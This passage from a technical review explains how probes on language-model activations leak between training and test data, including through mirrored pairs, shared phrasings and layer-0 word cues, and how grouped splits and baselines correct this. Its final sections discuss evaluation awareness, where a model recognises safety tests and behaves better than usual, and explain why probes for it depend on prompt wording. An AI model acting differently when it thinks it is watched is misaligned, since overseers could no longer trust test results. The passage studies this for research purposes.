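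A short calculation shows how much such a leak can add. Let f be the share of test rows whose mirror image is in the training set, T the probe's accuracy on its training pairs, and G its accuracy on new pairs. The row split then reports

f × T + (1 − f) × G

Suppose f is 75 per cent, T is 93 per cent and G is 60 per cent. The reported accuracy is then about 85 per cent, close to version 1's 84.5 per cent. If someone had chosen the "preferred" replies by tossing coins and the probe had memorised the results, T would be 100 per cent and G would be 50 per cent, and with the same f the reported accuracy would be 87.5 per cent. A probe could memorise the results because, with 2,048 numbers per vector and no intercept, it can fit any preferences over up to 2,048 pairs, provided the difference vectors are linearly independent. Version 1's figure came from 1,000 examples.

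### Why the single-reply probe fell below chance

For the single-reply probe, the two rows of a pair were near-copies rather than mirror images. They shared everything except the last reply, but had opposite labels. Kirin found that 74 per cent of the test replies had their partner in the training set.

The vectors of a pair can be written as

preferred reply = c + δ

rejected reply = c − δ

where c is the average of the two and mostly reflects the shared conversation, while δ is half the difference between them. Suppose the preferred reply is in the training set and the rejected one is in the test set. The probe can fit the training row by giving a high score to c, which amounts to recognising the conversation. But the rejected reply contains c as well, so it also gets a high score, and the probe labels it "preferred". The test reply has received its partner's label, which is always the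 wrong one.

Logistic regression tends to do this whenever only one of the two replies is in the training set. With a penalty of (λ/2)|w|² on the weights, the fitted weights satisfy

w = (1/λ) Σ (yⱼ − pⱼ) xⱼ

where the sum runs over the training rows, yⱼ is the label of row j and pⱼ is the probability that the fitted probe gives it. All vectors are measured from the training average, which changes only the offset b. Every training row with label 1 adds a positive multiple of its own vector to w, and every row with label 0 adds a negative multiple.

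The preferred reply in the training set therefore adds a positive multiple of c + δ to w. Its effect on the score of the rejected reply in the test set is the same multiple of

(c + δ) · (c − δ) = |c|² − |δ|²

This is positive whenever c is longer than δ, as it is for near-copies, so it pushes the test reply towards the label "preferred". If the training set contains the rejected reply instead, the signs reverse and the preferred reply moves towards "rejected".

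If both replies are in the training set, their joint contribution to w, apart from the factor 1/λ, is

(1 − p₁)(c + δ) − p₂(c − δ) = (1 − p₁ − p₂) c + (1 − p₁ + p₂) δ

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities for the preferred and the rejected reply. When the probe is unsure of both, p₁ and p₂ are close to 0.5, the multiple of c is close to zero, and the multiple of δ is close to 1. The shared conversation cancels and the difference between the replies remains. A split by pair guarantees this for every training pair, so recognising a conversation no longer helps the probe to fit its training data.

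Version 1's result implies very strong memorisation. If the probe was right on 55 per cent of the replies without a partner in the training set, as it was in version 3, an overall accuracy of 21.75 per cent means that it was right on only about 10 per cent of those that had a partner there. This is a rough estimate, because version 3 used different training data. Reversing every answer would have given an accuracy of 78.25 per cent, better than any classifier in the corrected experiments. That should have been a warning, but Kirin published the low score as the main evidence for the comparison theory.

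### The same sign in question answering and city names

The same mechanism explains why Yen's probe had an accuracy of 0.244 at layer 8, which rose to 0.56 under a grouped split. Yen trained the probe on 852 activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The question-answering data came from NQ-Swap, which pairs each passage with an opposite-label copy in which the answer is replaced with another of the same kind.

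The leak did not reverse the result at every layer. Layer 20 had the highest accuracy under the row split, and it still averaged 0.88 when Yen split by example. The formula for w suggests that this is because a test row's partner pushes its score the wrong way, but hundreds of other training rows push it the right way if the two classes differ in a consistent direction. Leakage between opposite-label twins should therefore lower accuracy most where the real signal is weakest. In Yen's experiment, it probably exaggerated the improvement from early to late layers.

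Opposite labels can also cause below-chance scores when the related texts are less alike than twins. In the AI Alignment Forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) took 1,500 statements such as "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand" and 1,500 negated ones, trained probes on a random 80 per cent of each set, and tested them on the rest. The main experiment used the open model LLaMA-2-13B, and a control used a copy with shuffled weights, which could no longer do any useful computation.

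Some of the control's probes scored below 50 per cent. A reader asked in the comments how this was possible, since a probe that finds nothing can always predict the more common class. Marks suggested that the probes were using country names. A name like "India" occurs equally often in true and false statements in the full dataset, so it does not help predict truth there. But if it occurs more often in true statements in a random training set, it must occur more often in false ones in the test set.

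Another commenter gave a numerical example of this. Suppose ten statements mention India and five of them are true. If five true and three false ones are in the training set, the two left for the test set are both false, and a probe that has learned "India means true" gets both wrong. In general, if the training set has k more true than false statements about India, the test set has k more false than true ones, so a probe that relies on the name does worse than chance on them. The same arithmetic gave a useless classifier a leave-one-out score of zero in the worked example.

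One suggestion in the thread was to draw both sets at random with replacement. This would break the forced balance, but it could also put the same statement in both sets. A grouped split avoids both problems by keeping each statement with its negation. Each pair in the training set then contains one true and one false statement about the same country, so country names cannot predict truth there.

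### Identical activations in different folds

Near-copies with the same label raise a probe's score, and researchers overlook this more easily because they hoped for a high score. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) found such copies while investigating a control that had worked suspiciously well.

The study used five open models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. Zolfaghari made two versions of each, one fine-tuned (trained further) on correct answers and one on plausible but wrong answers, and trained probes to tell their activations apart. The best AUROC was at least 0.9997 for every model. To check whether the probes were merely detecting fine-tuning, Zolfaghari made two more versions of each model and fine-tuned them on random data unrelated to honesty. A probe should have found little to distinguish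 these two versions, but its AUROC was again close to 1.

Comparing the activation vectors pair by pair showed that some were bit-for-bit identical. This can happen when a dataset repeats short or formulaic answers, because averaging over the tokens of the same text gives the same vector. Ordinary cross-validation had put copies of one vector in different folds, so the probe could match a test vector to its copy in the training set. Zolfaghari then gave each cluster of identical or nearly identical vectors a group number and kept each cluster in one fold.

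The corrected AUROC was still between 0.99 and 1.00 from layer 1 onwards in all five models, so the high score did not depend on the leak. Fine-tuning changes the activations whatever the training data contain, and a probe can use that change to distinguish the versions of the model. Grouping the texts cannot remove this non-lexical confound, because the same change appears in the activations for every text from one version.

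The mark explains only part of the main result, if any. The direction that separated the two control versions was nearly perpendicular to the one that separated honest from dishonest versions, with an average cosine similarity below 0.05. Removing the control direction made the honesty probe less confident, raising its log-loss (the error that training minimises) by 4 to 23 per cent. Zolfaghari also grouped the main experiment by question, so that the correct and incorrect answers to a question stayed together. This lowered the AUROC by at most 0.0192, and by less than 0.007 in most models.

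### What counts as one group

Each of these corrections required deciding which rows belong together. These were the two replies in each pair for Ouro and the copies of each vector for the fine-tuned models. In other datasets, two texts may be connected in a way that isn't visible in the texts themselves.

An example is *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026), a collection of synthetic patient messages in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. It was meant to train a text classifier, not a probe, to judge how urgently a patient needs care. A program generated the first version, which had a million rows in four languages, by placing 184 symptom phrases in frames made up of an opening, a time expression, a closing line and similar parts. The symptom phrase determined the urgency label.

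One of the two test sets held out whole families of phrases. The program's record of the split correctly listed zero evaluation rows whose exact text occurred in the training set and zero families on both sides. But a phrase could occur in more than one family, and the record also showed that all 114,321 evaluation rows used a phrase that occurred in training. A classifier could label every one of them by recognising the phrase. Bayizere notes that the record had included this figure from the start, but nobody had read that field.

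The second version is in Kinyarwanda only, has 330,000 rows from 165 phrases, and holds out groups of phrases. At first, Bayizere linked two phrases if one contained the other, or if deleting parts of the longer one gave the shorter one. A model trained on the longer phrase has already been trained on everything in the shorter one, even though a search for exact matches finds no overlap.

This rule missed the most important connection, which was between two phrasings of the same symptom. Most symptoms had one phrasing for the patient and one for a relative or carer, such as "I have a fever and a rash all over my body" and "My child has a fever and a rash all over the body". Both describe the same condition and have the same label. According to Bayizere's notes, the rule put the two phrasings in different groups for 60 of the 61 symptoms that had both, although no released script reproduces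 that count.

Measuring string similarity would not have helped. The beginning of a Kinyarwanda verb changes with the grammatical person, and the carer's phrasing usually starts with a placeholder for the relative, so the two versions often do not even start with the same letter. In the fever example, they share 4 of their 10 distinct words, a similarity of 0.4, while KinyaMed's near-duplicate test requires 0.85. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would probably also have joined phrases about different symptoms that share common words.

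Bayizere solved the problem with information from outside the texts. The people who wrote the phrases had recorded which symptom each one described, and the program now joins all phrases recorded under the same symptom. If the record names a phrase that is not in the collection, the program stops with an error, because ignoring the entry would leave that symptom's other phrasings unjoined. A researcher who received the same phrases as a plain list, which is how such datasets are often published, could not have made this correction.

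### Joining linked texts into groups

Phrases in KinyaMed can be linked by their wording or by the list of symptoms, and the two kinds of link can combine. Suppose phrase A is contained in phrase B, and the list matches B and C to the same symptom. A and C then have to be in the same group, even if they have no words in common and no direct link. If A were in the training set and C in the test set, B would be separated from one of them whichever set it was in.

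Two texts belong in the same group if they are linked directly or through a chain of other linked texts. If each text is a point in a graph and each link is a line between two points, these groups are the graph's connected components. Extending direct links to indirect ones is called taking the transitive closure. Connected components are the smallest groups that keep every pair of linked texts on the same side of the split.

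1. Put every text in a group of its own.
2. Go through the list of links, and for each one merge the two groups that contain its ends.
3. When the list is finished, assign whole groups to folds.
4. Count the links that run between the training set and the test set. The count has to be zero.

Two texts are linked if a probe could use one to label the other, for example because they share a phrasing, an item, a source or an activation vector, or because one negates the other.

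In GSM-Symbolic, the word-problem benchmark from Qiu's study, grouping templates by their source question gives 100 groups of two or three templates. With this grouping, the estimate fell from 0.42 to 0.28 when the smaller side of the split contained 15 questions, but returned to 0.42 when it contained 24. The small number of questions may therefore explain the whole drop.

Kirin recommends the final count as a routine check. Earlier versions of a companion paper had the same kind of leak. The code for the current version, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), verifies that no question has answers in both the training and test sets. However, the check covers only the links on the list. KinyaMed's first version would have passed it for exact copies and families but failed it for phrases.

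Joining texts also reduces the number of independent test cases. KinyaMed's final evaluation set has 17,942 rows, but they come from nine sentences in five groups. Bayizere's acceptance check counts sentences instead of rows and returns no verdict on a set this small.

In some datasets the rule puts every row in one group, which leaves nothing to split. This happens in the worked example with 20 phrasings and 30 topics if rows are linked whenever they share a phrasing or a topic. Any two rows are then connected through a third that has the phrasing of one and the topic of the other, so all 600 form a single group. The researcher can still hold out both phrasings and topics, but only by dropping the rows that connect the training and test sets. A loose similarity measure can have the same effect by linking unrelated texts through a chain of partial matches. It is therefore better to start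 from known links, such as a shared template or source, and to add similarity links only above a strict threshold.

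## Sentiment and account-state probes: perfect scores at layer 0, and labels that word counts cannot give

Holding out words does not help much if a probe can treat a new word like one it was trained on. Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, found this problem with Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google. The probe had to distinguish fixed templates containing a positive adjective from those containing a negative one. Leung trained it on 144 prompts and tested it on 48, with no adjectives shared between the two sets. Accuracy was still 100 per cent at layer 0, where the model has not yet computed anything, and stayed there through most of the 26 layers. In the deepest layers it fell to between 96 and 98 per cent, or one or two mistakes.

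Leung also trained probes on shuffled labels. The accuracy gap between the real and shuffled-label probes was largest at layer 3, where it reached 0.73. Accuracy cannot exceed 1.00, so the shuffled-label probe must have scored 0.27 or less, far below chance. The shuffled labels probably happened to run slightly against the real ones. Sentiment is so easy to read in these vectors that a probe could have learned the reversed pattern and then got most test prompts wrong. Averaging over several shuffles would give a fairer comparison, but the control still could not have revealed the problem, just as it could not with the birdhouse messages.

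### A layer-0 probe is a bag-of-words classifier

Leung's probe used the average of all the token vectors in a prompt. At layer 0 a token t has the same embedding e(t) wherever it occurs, so for a prompt of n tokens the probe computes

w · x + b = (1/n) Σ [w · e(t) + b]

where the sum runs over the tokens. The expression in brackets is a fixed score for each token. The probe adds up these scores and divides by the length, and the sign of the sum decides the label. Word order makes no difference. (Some older models, such as BERT, add a position vector to each embedding, but after averaging this contributes only a term that depends on length.)

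An ordinary word-count classifier learns a separate weight for every word. The layer-0 probe has only one weight for each dimension of the embedding, and every token's score follows from those. This is a constraint, since the probe cannot choose the scores of a large vocabulary freely. But it also gives the probe a score for words that never occurred in training. Write the embedding of "glorious" as the embedding of "wonderful" plus a difference d. Then

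w · e("glorious") = w · e("wonderful") + w · d

If d is short, or nearly at right angles to w, the two words get almost the same score. Models learn their embeddings from the contexts in which words occur, so words with similar uses tend to be close together. Leung gives this as the reason for the perfect score.

The probe needs only one direction along which positive adjectives consistently differ from negative ones. The adjectives do not have to be close neighbours, and opposites such as "wonderful" and "terrible" may have fairly similar embeddings because they occur in similar contexts.

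A word-count baseline would not have revealed any of this, as in the worked example with synonyms of "honestly". It has no learned weights for the test adjectives, so it would score about 50 per cent if each template appears equally often with both kinds of adjective.

Leung's result shows that the sentiment of these prompts is linearly readable, and the layer-0 score does not count against that claim. The polarity of an adjective is a legitimate part of sentiment, and the probe detected it in words it had not been trained on. But the result does not show where the model computes sentiment, because the sentiment of these prompts was already fully readable at layer 0.

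Averaging also weakens the signal from any single word in a long text, because each of the n words contributes only 1/n of the average. The ambition probe of Abdelwahab and colleagues, which reached 87 per cent on averaged layer-0 vectors, used texts of one to three sentences. They also wrote 50 stories of 32 sentences in which ambition appeared in only two. On these, a probe on the running average of the vectors failed to track the concept, even at layer 13. A probe on the latest word's vector did much better, and its average output rose above 0.5 in the two sentences and fell back afterwards. A low layer-0 score on long texts may therefore mean only that averaging has diluted a telltale word.

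### How word information reaches later layers

Leung's nearly flat curve does not require any later layer to process sentiment. In models of this kind, each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. After layer L, a token's vector is

h = e + (output of layer 1) + … + (output of layer L)

and the original embedding e is still part of the sum. Unless later outputs cancel it along the sentiment direction, a probe at layer 20 can read what was already readable at layer 0.

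The embedding changes as it passes through the model, though. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained a linear probe at each layer to identify the token at each position in Wikipedia text. They tested several models, including a larger Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters. The probes identified tokens very well in the earliest layers and worst in roughly the middle half of the network. Accuracy then partly recovered before falling again near the end.

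The same study gives a reason to doubt that the middle layers are the safest place for a probe. Rizwan and colleagues took sentences such as "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes" and compared each with a paraphrase and with a near-copy that had a different meaning, such as one in which the boxes were closed. A layer passed if the sentence and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the near-copy. Errors occurred at every depth and were most frequent in about the same middle layers where tokens were hardest to identify. Shared wording can therefore still affect a layer's vectors when a linear probe can no longer identify the individual words.

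A sentiment probe does not need to identify the exact adjective. Li and Subramani (2025) found in *Model Internal Sleuthing* that a word's identity becomes less accessible in later layers, while its inflection, such as whether it is plural, stays readable throughout. Many adjectives share a polarity, just as many words share an inflection. A probe could therefore keep reading polarity after the exact adjective has become hard to recover, which would produce a curve like Leung's. A model that recomputes sentiment at every layer would produce a similar curve, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

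### A label that depends on two words

For a second experiment, Leung chose a label that no single word gives away. Half of the prompts negated the adjective, and the label was the sentiment of the whole:

| | "wonderful" | "terrible" |
|---|---|---|
| Without "not" | positive | negative |
| With "not" | negative | positive |

The label is an exclusive-or, positive if the prompt contains either a positive adjective or a "not", and negative if it contains both or neither. Each adjective occurs equally often in both classes, and so does "not".

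No classifier that adds up scores for single words can get all four cases right. Let p and q be the scores of "wonderful" and "terrible", n the score of "not", and r the score of the rest of the template, with positive totals meaning "positive". Then the classifier needs

r + p > 0 > r + q, and therefore p > q

r + n + q > 0 > r + n + p, and therefore q > p

which is impossible. The proof also covers the layer-0 probe, because its label depends on the sign of a sum of token scores.

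It rules out a perfect score, but not a score of 75 per cent. A classifier that accepts "wonderful" without "not" and rejects everything else is right in three of the four cases. Logistic regression on word counts does not produce this classifier, because its training loss is lowest when all the weights are zero. If every word is equally frequent in both classes, the contributions of the two classes cancel in the formula for the fitted weights in the section on preference probes. Consistent with this, Leung's word-count baseline scored at chance.

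With 192 training prompts and 64 test prompts, the probe's accuracy was as follows:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The probe's score stayed at 1.00 in the remaining layers, and the shuffled-label probe stayed near chance. Leung reads the rise as starting at layer 1. But even if the 64 prompts were independent, the score of a probe that guesses at random would have a standard deviation of about 0.06, so the values at layers 1 to 3 are weak evidence of a rise. The prompts share adjectives and templates, which makes the real uncertainty larger. The rise is clear from layer 4 onwards.

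Compared with the sentiment experiment, this is much better evidence that the model's layers contribute something. But the label is out of reach only for methods that treat words separately. A baseline that also counts adjacent word pairs can represent it exactly, for example with these weights:

| Feature | "wonderful" | "terrible" | "not wonderful" | "not terrible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | +1 | −1 | −2 | +2 |

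The prompt "not wonderful" then scores 1 − 2 = −1, and "not terrible" scores −1 + 2 = +1. This baseline works only for pairs that also occur in training. If the test adjectives are new, it has no weights for them and its accuracy falls to about chance.

A tougher baseline could also handle new adjectives. The layer-0 probe from the first experiment classified unseen adjectives perfectly, so a short program could reverse its answer whenever the prompt contains "not". On templates this simple, the program would probably score close to 100 per cent without using any layer above the embeddings. Leung's result therefore shows that by layer 8 the model has combined two pieces of word information into one that a linear probe can read. It does not show that the probe would recognise other forms of negation. One could test this by training the probe on "not" and testing it on "hardly" or "far from",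 which would amount to a grouped split by type of negation.

### Causal evidence on negation

Leung points out that a probe shows at what depth a label becomes readable, not which parts of the model produce it. The post calls the first eight layers the label's "allocation zone", a term from *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026). But in the revised version of August 2026, Henry warns that such a zone does not locate the cause.

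To find the parts responsible, researchers have to intervene on the model. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", by blocking the flow of information between positions at chosen layers and observing how the next word changes. In Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, attention first moves "not" to the position of "amphibian". Attention in the middle layers then carries a combined representation of "not an amphibian" to the end of the prompt, where it favours answers such as "mammal". The models also suppress the negated concept directly, but this plays a smaller part. Leung's second label requires the same kind of combination as "not an amphibian".

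A model can build this representation, with a perfect probe score in its middle layers, and still answer wrongly. On the negated prompts, Llama-3.1-8B preferred the correct answer only 50.5 per cent of the time, although adding the negation shifted its preference in the right direction for 97.4 per cent of the prompts. Zhou and colleagues traced the errors to attention in late layers, which favours words associated with "amphibian" even when the prompt contains "not". Disabling attention from a well-chosen layer onwards raised accuracy to 67.8 per cent.

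There is also causal evidence from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B itself. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference in activations between 150 pairs of sentences that differed only in negation. They added or subtracted this average while the model translated other sentences. Adding it to affirmative English sentences produced a negated translation in 86.9 per cent of cases, and subtracting it from negated ones removed the negation in 77.0 per cent. Random directions usually had no effect. The predicates in the test sentences did not occur in the 150 pairs, so the effect does not depend on particular verbs.

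One small result suggests that the average difference encodes more than the presence of a word like "not". Across six models, 44 negated Chinese sentences were translated into English with a word such as "unwilling" instead of an explicit "not", and subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 68.2 per cent of them. That figure is rough, since it represents only about 30 sentences. The experiment also tests only negation, not whether the model uses the combined sentiment label that Leung's probe reads.

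### Reading an account's state from a list of events

Word order can serve the same purpose as negation in a probing experiment, because word counts ignore it. In August 2026, an informal experiment used word order to test whether Qwen2.5-1.5B, another small open model, keeps track of a login session. The experiment used about 4,000 artificial sessions containing tool calls, their results and irrelevant filler. In these sessions, reading is always allowed, but writing requires a login. Three failed login attempts lock the account permanently, and logging out resets the count of failures.

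The session is always in one of six states: logged in, locked, logged out with zero, one or two failures, or "rule broken", which is also permanent. The transcripts list the events but not the state, and the third failed attempt produces the same error message as the first two. The author trained a logistic regression to predict the state from the activations after each event, and put each session entirely in either the training set or the test set.

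| Test positions | Word counts | Best possible without order | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.9% | – | 88.6% |
| Only those where order decides | 53% | 60.4% | 80.8% |

Always guessing the most common state would give 20 per cent accuracy. Word counts do far better because the events often determine the state regardless of their order. For example, if a session consists of three failed logins, the account is locked.

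The second row covers the other cases. A session with one login and one logout ends logged in or logged out depending on which came last. An order-blind method must give the same answer for all positions that have the same events in the same numbers, so it does best by choosing the most common state in each such group. If six of ten positions in a group are "logged out", it gets at most six right. Adding these maxima over all groups and dividing by the total number of positions gives the 60.4 per cent, the best score any order-blind method could reach.

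No classifier given only the count of each event can exceed this ceiling. The probe exceeded it by 20 points, so its input must contain information about the order of events. Beating a weak baseline would be less informative, because the baseline may score low only because it is a bad classifier.

It need not contain much. In the example with one login and one logout, the latest event is enough. The author read the activations at each new event, and a vector taken there will carry more information about recent events than early ones. A baseline given the last two or three events might also exceed 60.4 per cent. Without that baseline, the result does not show whether the model follows the whole session or mostly retains its latest part.

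The probe failed where recent events are not enough to determine the state. It identified "logged in" and "zero failures" about 96 per cent of the time, but "two failures" only 70 per cent of the time, confusing it mainly with "locked". Telling these two apart requires counting the failed attempts. When choosing only between these two states, at positions where the order of events determines the answer, the probe was right 50.8 per cent of the time, and no other layer did meaningfully better. Stating the rules at the start of the transcript raised this only to 56 per cent.

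The errors also depended on how many turns of filler followed the last failed attempt. The probe recognised "two failures" 82 per cent of the time immediately after the attempt, 34 per cent after two to four turns of filler, and 10 per cent after five to eight. For "locked", accuracy rose from 59 to as much as 96 per cent. The author took this to mean that the model becomes more certain of a lock as time passes. But locks are permanent, so a long stretch without another attempt may be more common in locked sessions, and the probe could have learned to use it as a cue. Such a confound would lie in the structure of the transcripts, so a word list would not necessarily reveal it.

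To test whether the model had stored a wrong count or no count, the author trained two more probes on separate halves of the training data. If the model had stored a wrong state, both probes should have found the same one. They agreed on only 34 per cent of the original probe's errors, so the author concluded that the probe was guessing. This low agreement fits poorly with the drift towards "locked", because two probes that shared that tendency should have agreed more often. The failure to count is well supported, but its cause is less clear.

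### Control labels tied to phrasing

The author found with a control that grouping by session still left the same phrasings in both the training and test data. In this control, the probe had to predict random labels that depended only on the transcript's wording. As with the coin-toss labels in the worked example, a high score would mean that the probe recognised phrasings from training.

The control scored well enough in the early layers to show that the probes there were partly memorising templates. The real task had its highest accuracy at layer 4, so choosing a layer by accuracy alone would have given a result that was hard to trust. The author moved the later analyses to layer 18, where accuracy was lower but the probes got less help from the wording.

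Some invented numbers show the reasoning:

| Layer | Account state | Phrasing labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92% | 85% | 7 points |
| 18 | 87% | 60% | 27 points |

The probe at layer 4 is better, but the evidence for it is weaker. Shuffling the labels event by event, like the row-by-row shuffle in the worked example, would have hidden this.

The difference is only a rough guide. A layer can contain both the phrasing and the true state, and a control score, whether high or low, does not prove whether the state probe relied on the phrasing. Moving to layer 18 makes the shortcut harder to use, but holding out whole phrasings would have removed it. The author repeated the experiments on a second set of sessions with different wording, but these also stated the rules at the beginning, so two things changed at once.

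Another control used a copy of the model with random weights. The probe scored much lower on this copy, and its accuracy fell with depth, so the high scores depend on what the model learned in training. Vocabulary could still contribute to those scores, because a trained model's embeddings place related words together, unlike random ones.

Leung's experiments and this one are informal studies of a single small model with artificial texts. Their designs are more reusable than their numerical results, and there is no reason to expect layers 8 and 18 to matter in other models.

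### Layer-0 baselines for claims about introspection

A layer-0 probe can also test claims that models can introspect on their own activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) used one in *Can LLMs Introspect?* to re-examine two studies reporting that models can predict labels derived from their own internal states.

In one of these, the researchers took short sentences describing actions, such as telling a crying baby that you love her. For each layer, they found the direction in which the model's activations varied most and split the sentences into two groups by their position along it. They then gave the model a prompt containing some sentences with their group labels and had it label new ones. Since the labels came from the model's activations, success seemed to show that the model could access those activations.

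Singh and colleagues trained linear probes on averaged layer-0 embeddings to predict the same labels, using 100 to 400 examples to match the number the model received at each point of the comparison. The probes matched or exceeded the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The words of a sentence were therefore enough to predict the label, and the model could have succeeded without access to its own states. The result is also relevant to Leung's flat curve, because the labels came from all layers of the model. Even in deep layers, the main way the activations differed was largely predictable from the input words.

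In another version of the task, Singh and colleagues took the labels from a probe for ethical violations that they had fitted to shuffled violation labels. The probe's output was still a function of the model's activations, so a model with real access to them could in principle have learned to predict it, but it no longer corresponded to anything in the meaning of the sentences. The model's accuracy fell to about the level achieved by always choosing the larger class.

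The second study used prompts that contradict a fact the model has learned, such as a claim that someone worked in London when the correct answer is Paris. Its labels divided the prompts into three classes by how strongly the model's activations represented one of the two answers. Singh and colleagues gave their probe only the layer-0 embeddings of two names from the prompt, such as the person and the false city. When predicting the strength of the correct answer in Gemma-3-27B, the probe had an accuracy of 0.57, compared with 0.48 for the model's own predictions. On a test set with equal-sized classes, where chance is 0.33, the figures were 0.53 and 0.45.

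This comparison is less even than the first. The probe had 450 training examples before balancing, whereas the model had 30 in its prompt. Singh and colleagues also split the 900 prompts at random. The prompts came in three versions, which attributed the false claim to a reliable source, an unreliable source or nobody. If the same fact occurred in more than one version, the same two names would have appeared in both training and test. A split by fact would show how accurate the probe is on names it was not trained on.

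## Evaluation-awareness probes and the wording of the prompt

A safety test can mislead if the model recognises it as a test and behaves better than usual. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use. Asking a model whether someone is testing it is a poor way to measure this ability, because the question suggests a test. Several groups have therefore looked for it in the model's activations.

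Unlike the probes in the earlier examples, most of their probes use a direction built from one set of prompts and applied unchanged to another. No training example can leak into the test set, so a grouped split would not correct anything. The wording of the prompts that define the direction, or of the texts used to score it, can still determine the score.

### A direction built from two averages

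Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", each with the choices yes and no. They ran every question twice, once with each answer filled in, and recorded the activations at the answer. At each layer, the direction is the difference between two averages:

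v = (1/n) Σ aᵢ − (1/n) Σ bᵢ

For question i, aᵢ is the vector for the answer that indicates a test, and bᵢ is the vector for the other answer. They balanced the letters A and B across the two kinds of answer, so v is not just the difference between the letters. To score a new text, they scaled v to length one, took its dot product with each token's activation vector, and averaged the results.

Nguyen and colleagues scored the probe on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half labelled "testing" and half "deployment", which means ordinary use, such as a request for a lecture about the critical path method. The probe's AUROC was 0.816 at the best of the 80 layers, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone, 0.598 for a count of special characters, and 0.517 for random directions. They concluded that the probe had found meaningful features, not spurious correlations, but none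 of these baselines used the words of the prompts. The probe also classified real users' maths questions as tests when they resembled benchmark problems, which suggests that format influenced some of its errors.

### Opposite trends with model size

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They scored each model by its largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| at any layer. The score uses the absolute value because a direction that ranks all the texts in reverse separates them just as well. The score rose with model size, and they proposed a power law that could forecast evaluation awareness in future models.

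Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found no such law in 11 models from three families. In Gemma 2, the best AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen2.5, it rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion to 0.792 at 3 billion, then dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion. In Manek's figures for all 11 models, the correlation between the best AUROC and the logarithm of model size is about −0.55.

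Both studies used the 203 questions from Nguyen and colleagues and the same 400 scoring prompts, but they tested different models. Chaudhary and colleagues left the Qwen family out of their main analysis because its small models scored unusually high, and they suspected that Qwen's training data had included evaluation datasets.

Studies that share the same questions can still use different prompts. According to *Hidden Evaluation Awareness*, an undated blog post, Chaudhary and colleagues included an instruction to guess "testing or deployment" both when building the direction and when scoring, while Nguyen and colleagues included it only when building the direction. The blog's author tried both options on Gemma 3. Adding the instruction when building the direction lowered the AUROC of the 1-billion-parameter model and raised that of the 4-billion-parameter model. A comparison of the two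 sizes therefore depends on whether the instruction is included at that stage.

### Six evaluation framings and six deployment framings

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, August 2026) tests how much the wording matters when everything else stays the same. Noël wrote six evaluation framings, which announce an evaluation, and six deployment framings, which describe ordinary use, and placed them around identical task texts. One evaluation framing tells the model that an oversight team is watching the session. The deployment framings include a private chat, a request from an app, and a job that the model is halfway through. Each framing is a phrasing into which the task text is inserted.

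Combining the framings gives 36 pairs, and each pair gives one direction per layer in every model. Noël scored the directions on the same 400 prompts as the earlier studies, again using the largest |AUROC − 0.5| at any layer. The table shows the scores of four Qwen2.5 models for three pairs that share an evaluation framing.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
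|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Request from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

The largest model scores highest in the first row, the second largest in the second row, and the smallest in the third. Over all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive and 15 negative values, so a researcher who chose only one pair could have reported a strong trend in either direction.

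A correlation based on four models is very noisy, however, so some variation in sign is to be expected. Noël found that each of the six evaluation framings gave both positive and negative trends, depending on the deployment framing. If every sign were a coin toss, the probability of this would be

[1 − 2 × (1/2)⁶]⁶ ≈ 0.83

so the sign changes alone do not show that the wording causes the trends. Noël therefore split the 400 scoring prompts into random halves 20 times and calculated each pair's slope on both halves. The two sets of slopes had a correlation of 0.776. Correcting for the smaller number of prompts in each half gives

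2 × 0.776 / (1 + 0.776) = 0.874

A pair of framings that gives a steep upward slope on one half of the prompts therefore tends to give one on the other half. The slopes had the same sign on both halves in only 70 per cent of cases, mainly because slopes near zero change sign easily. Noël discloses that an earlier version of the analysis used sign agreement as its criterion and missed its threshold of 75 per cent.

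Both halves used the same four models, so this test cannot show that a framing would give the same slope on other models. Noël repeated the crossed design on two further families. The correlations ranged from −0.622 to +0.999 on six Qwen3 models and from −0.843 to +0.995 on four OLMo-2 models. But 83 per cent of the OLMo-2 correlations were positive, so a randomly chosen pair would usually give an upward trend on that family.

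Noël attributes the disagreement between Chaudhary and Manek to wording, because both published correlations fall within the range for Qwen2.5. But that range covers nearly every possible correlation, and the two studies used the same contrast questions but different models. The experiment shows that wording can reverse a trend, but not that it caused this disagreement.

### Why more tasks do not improve the direction

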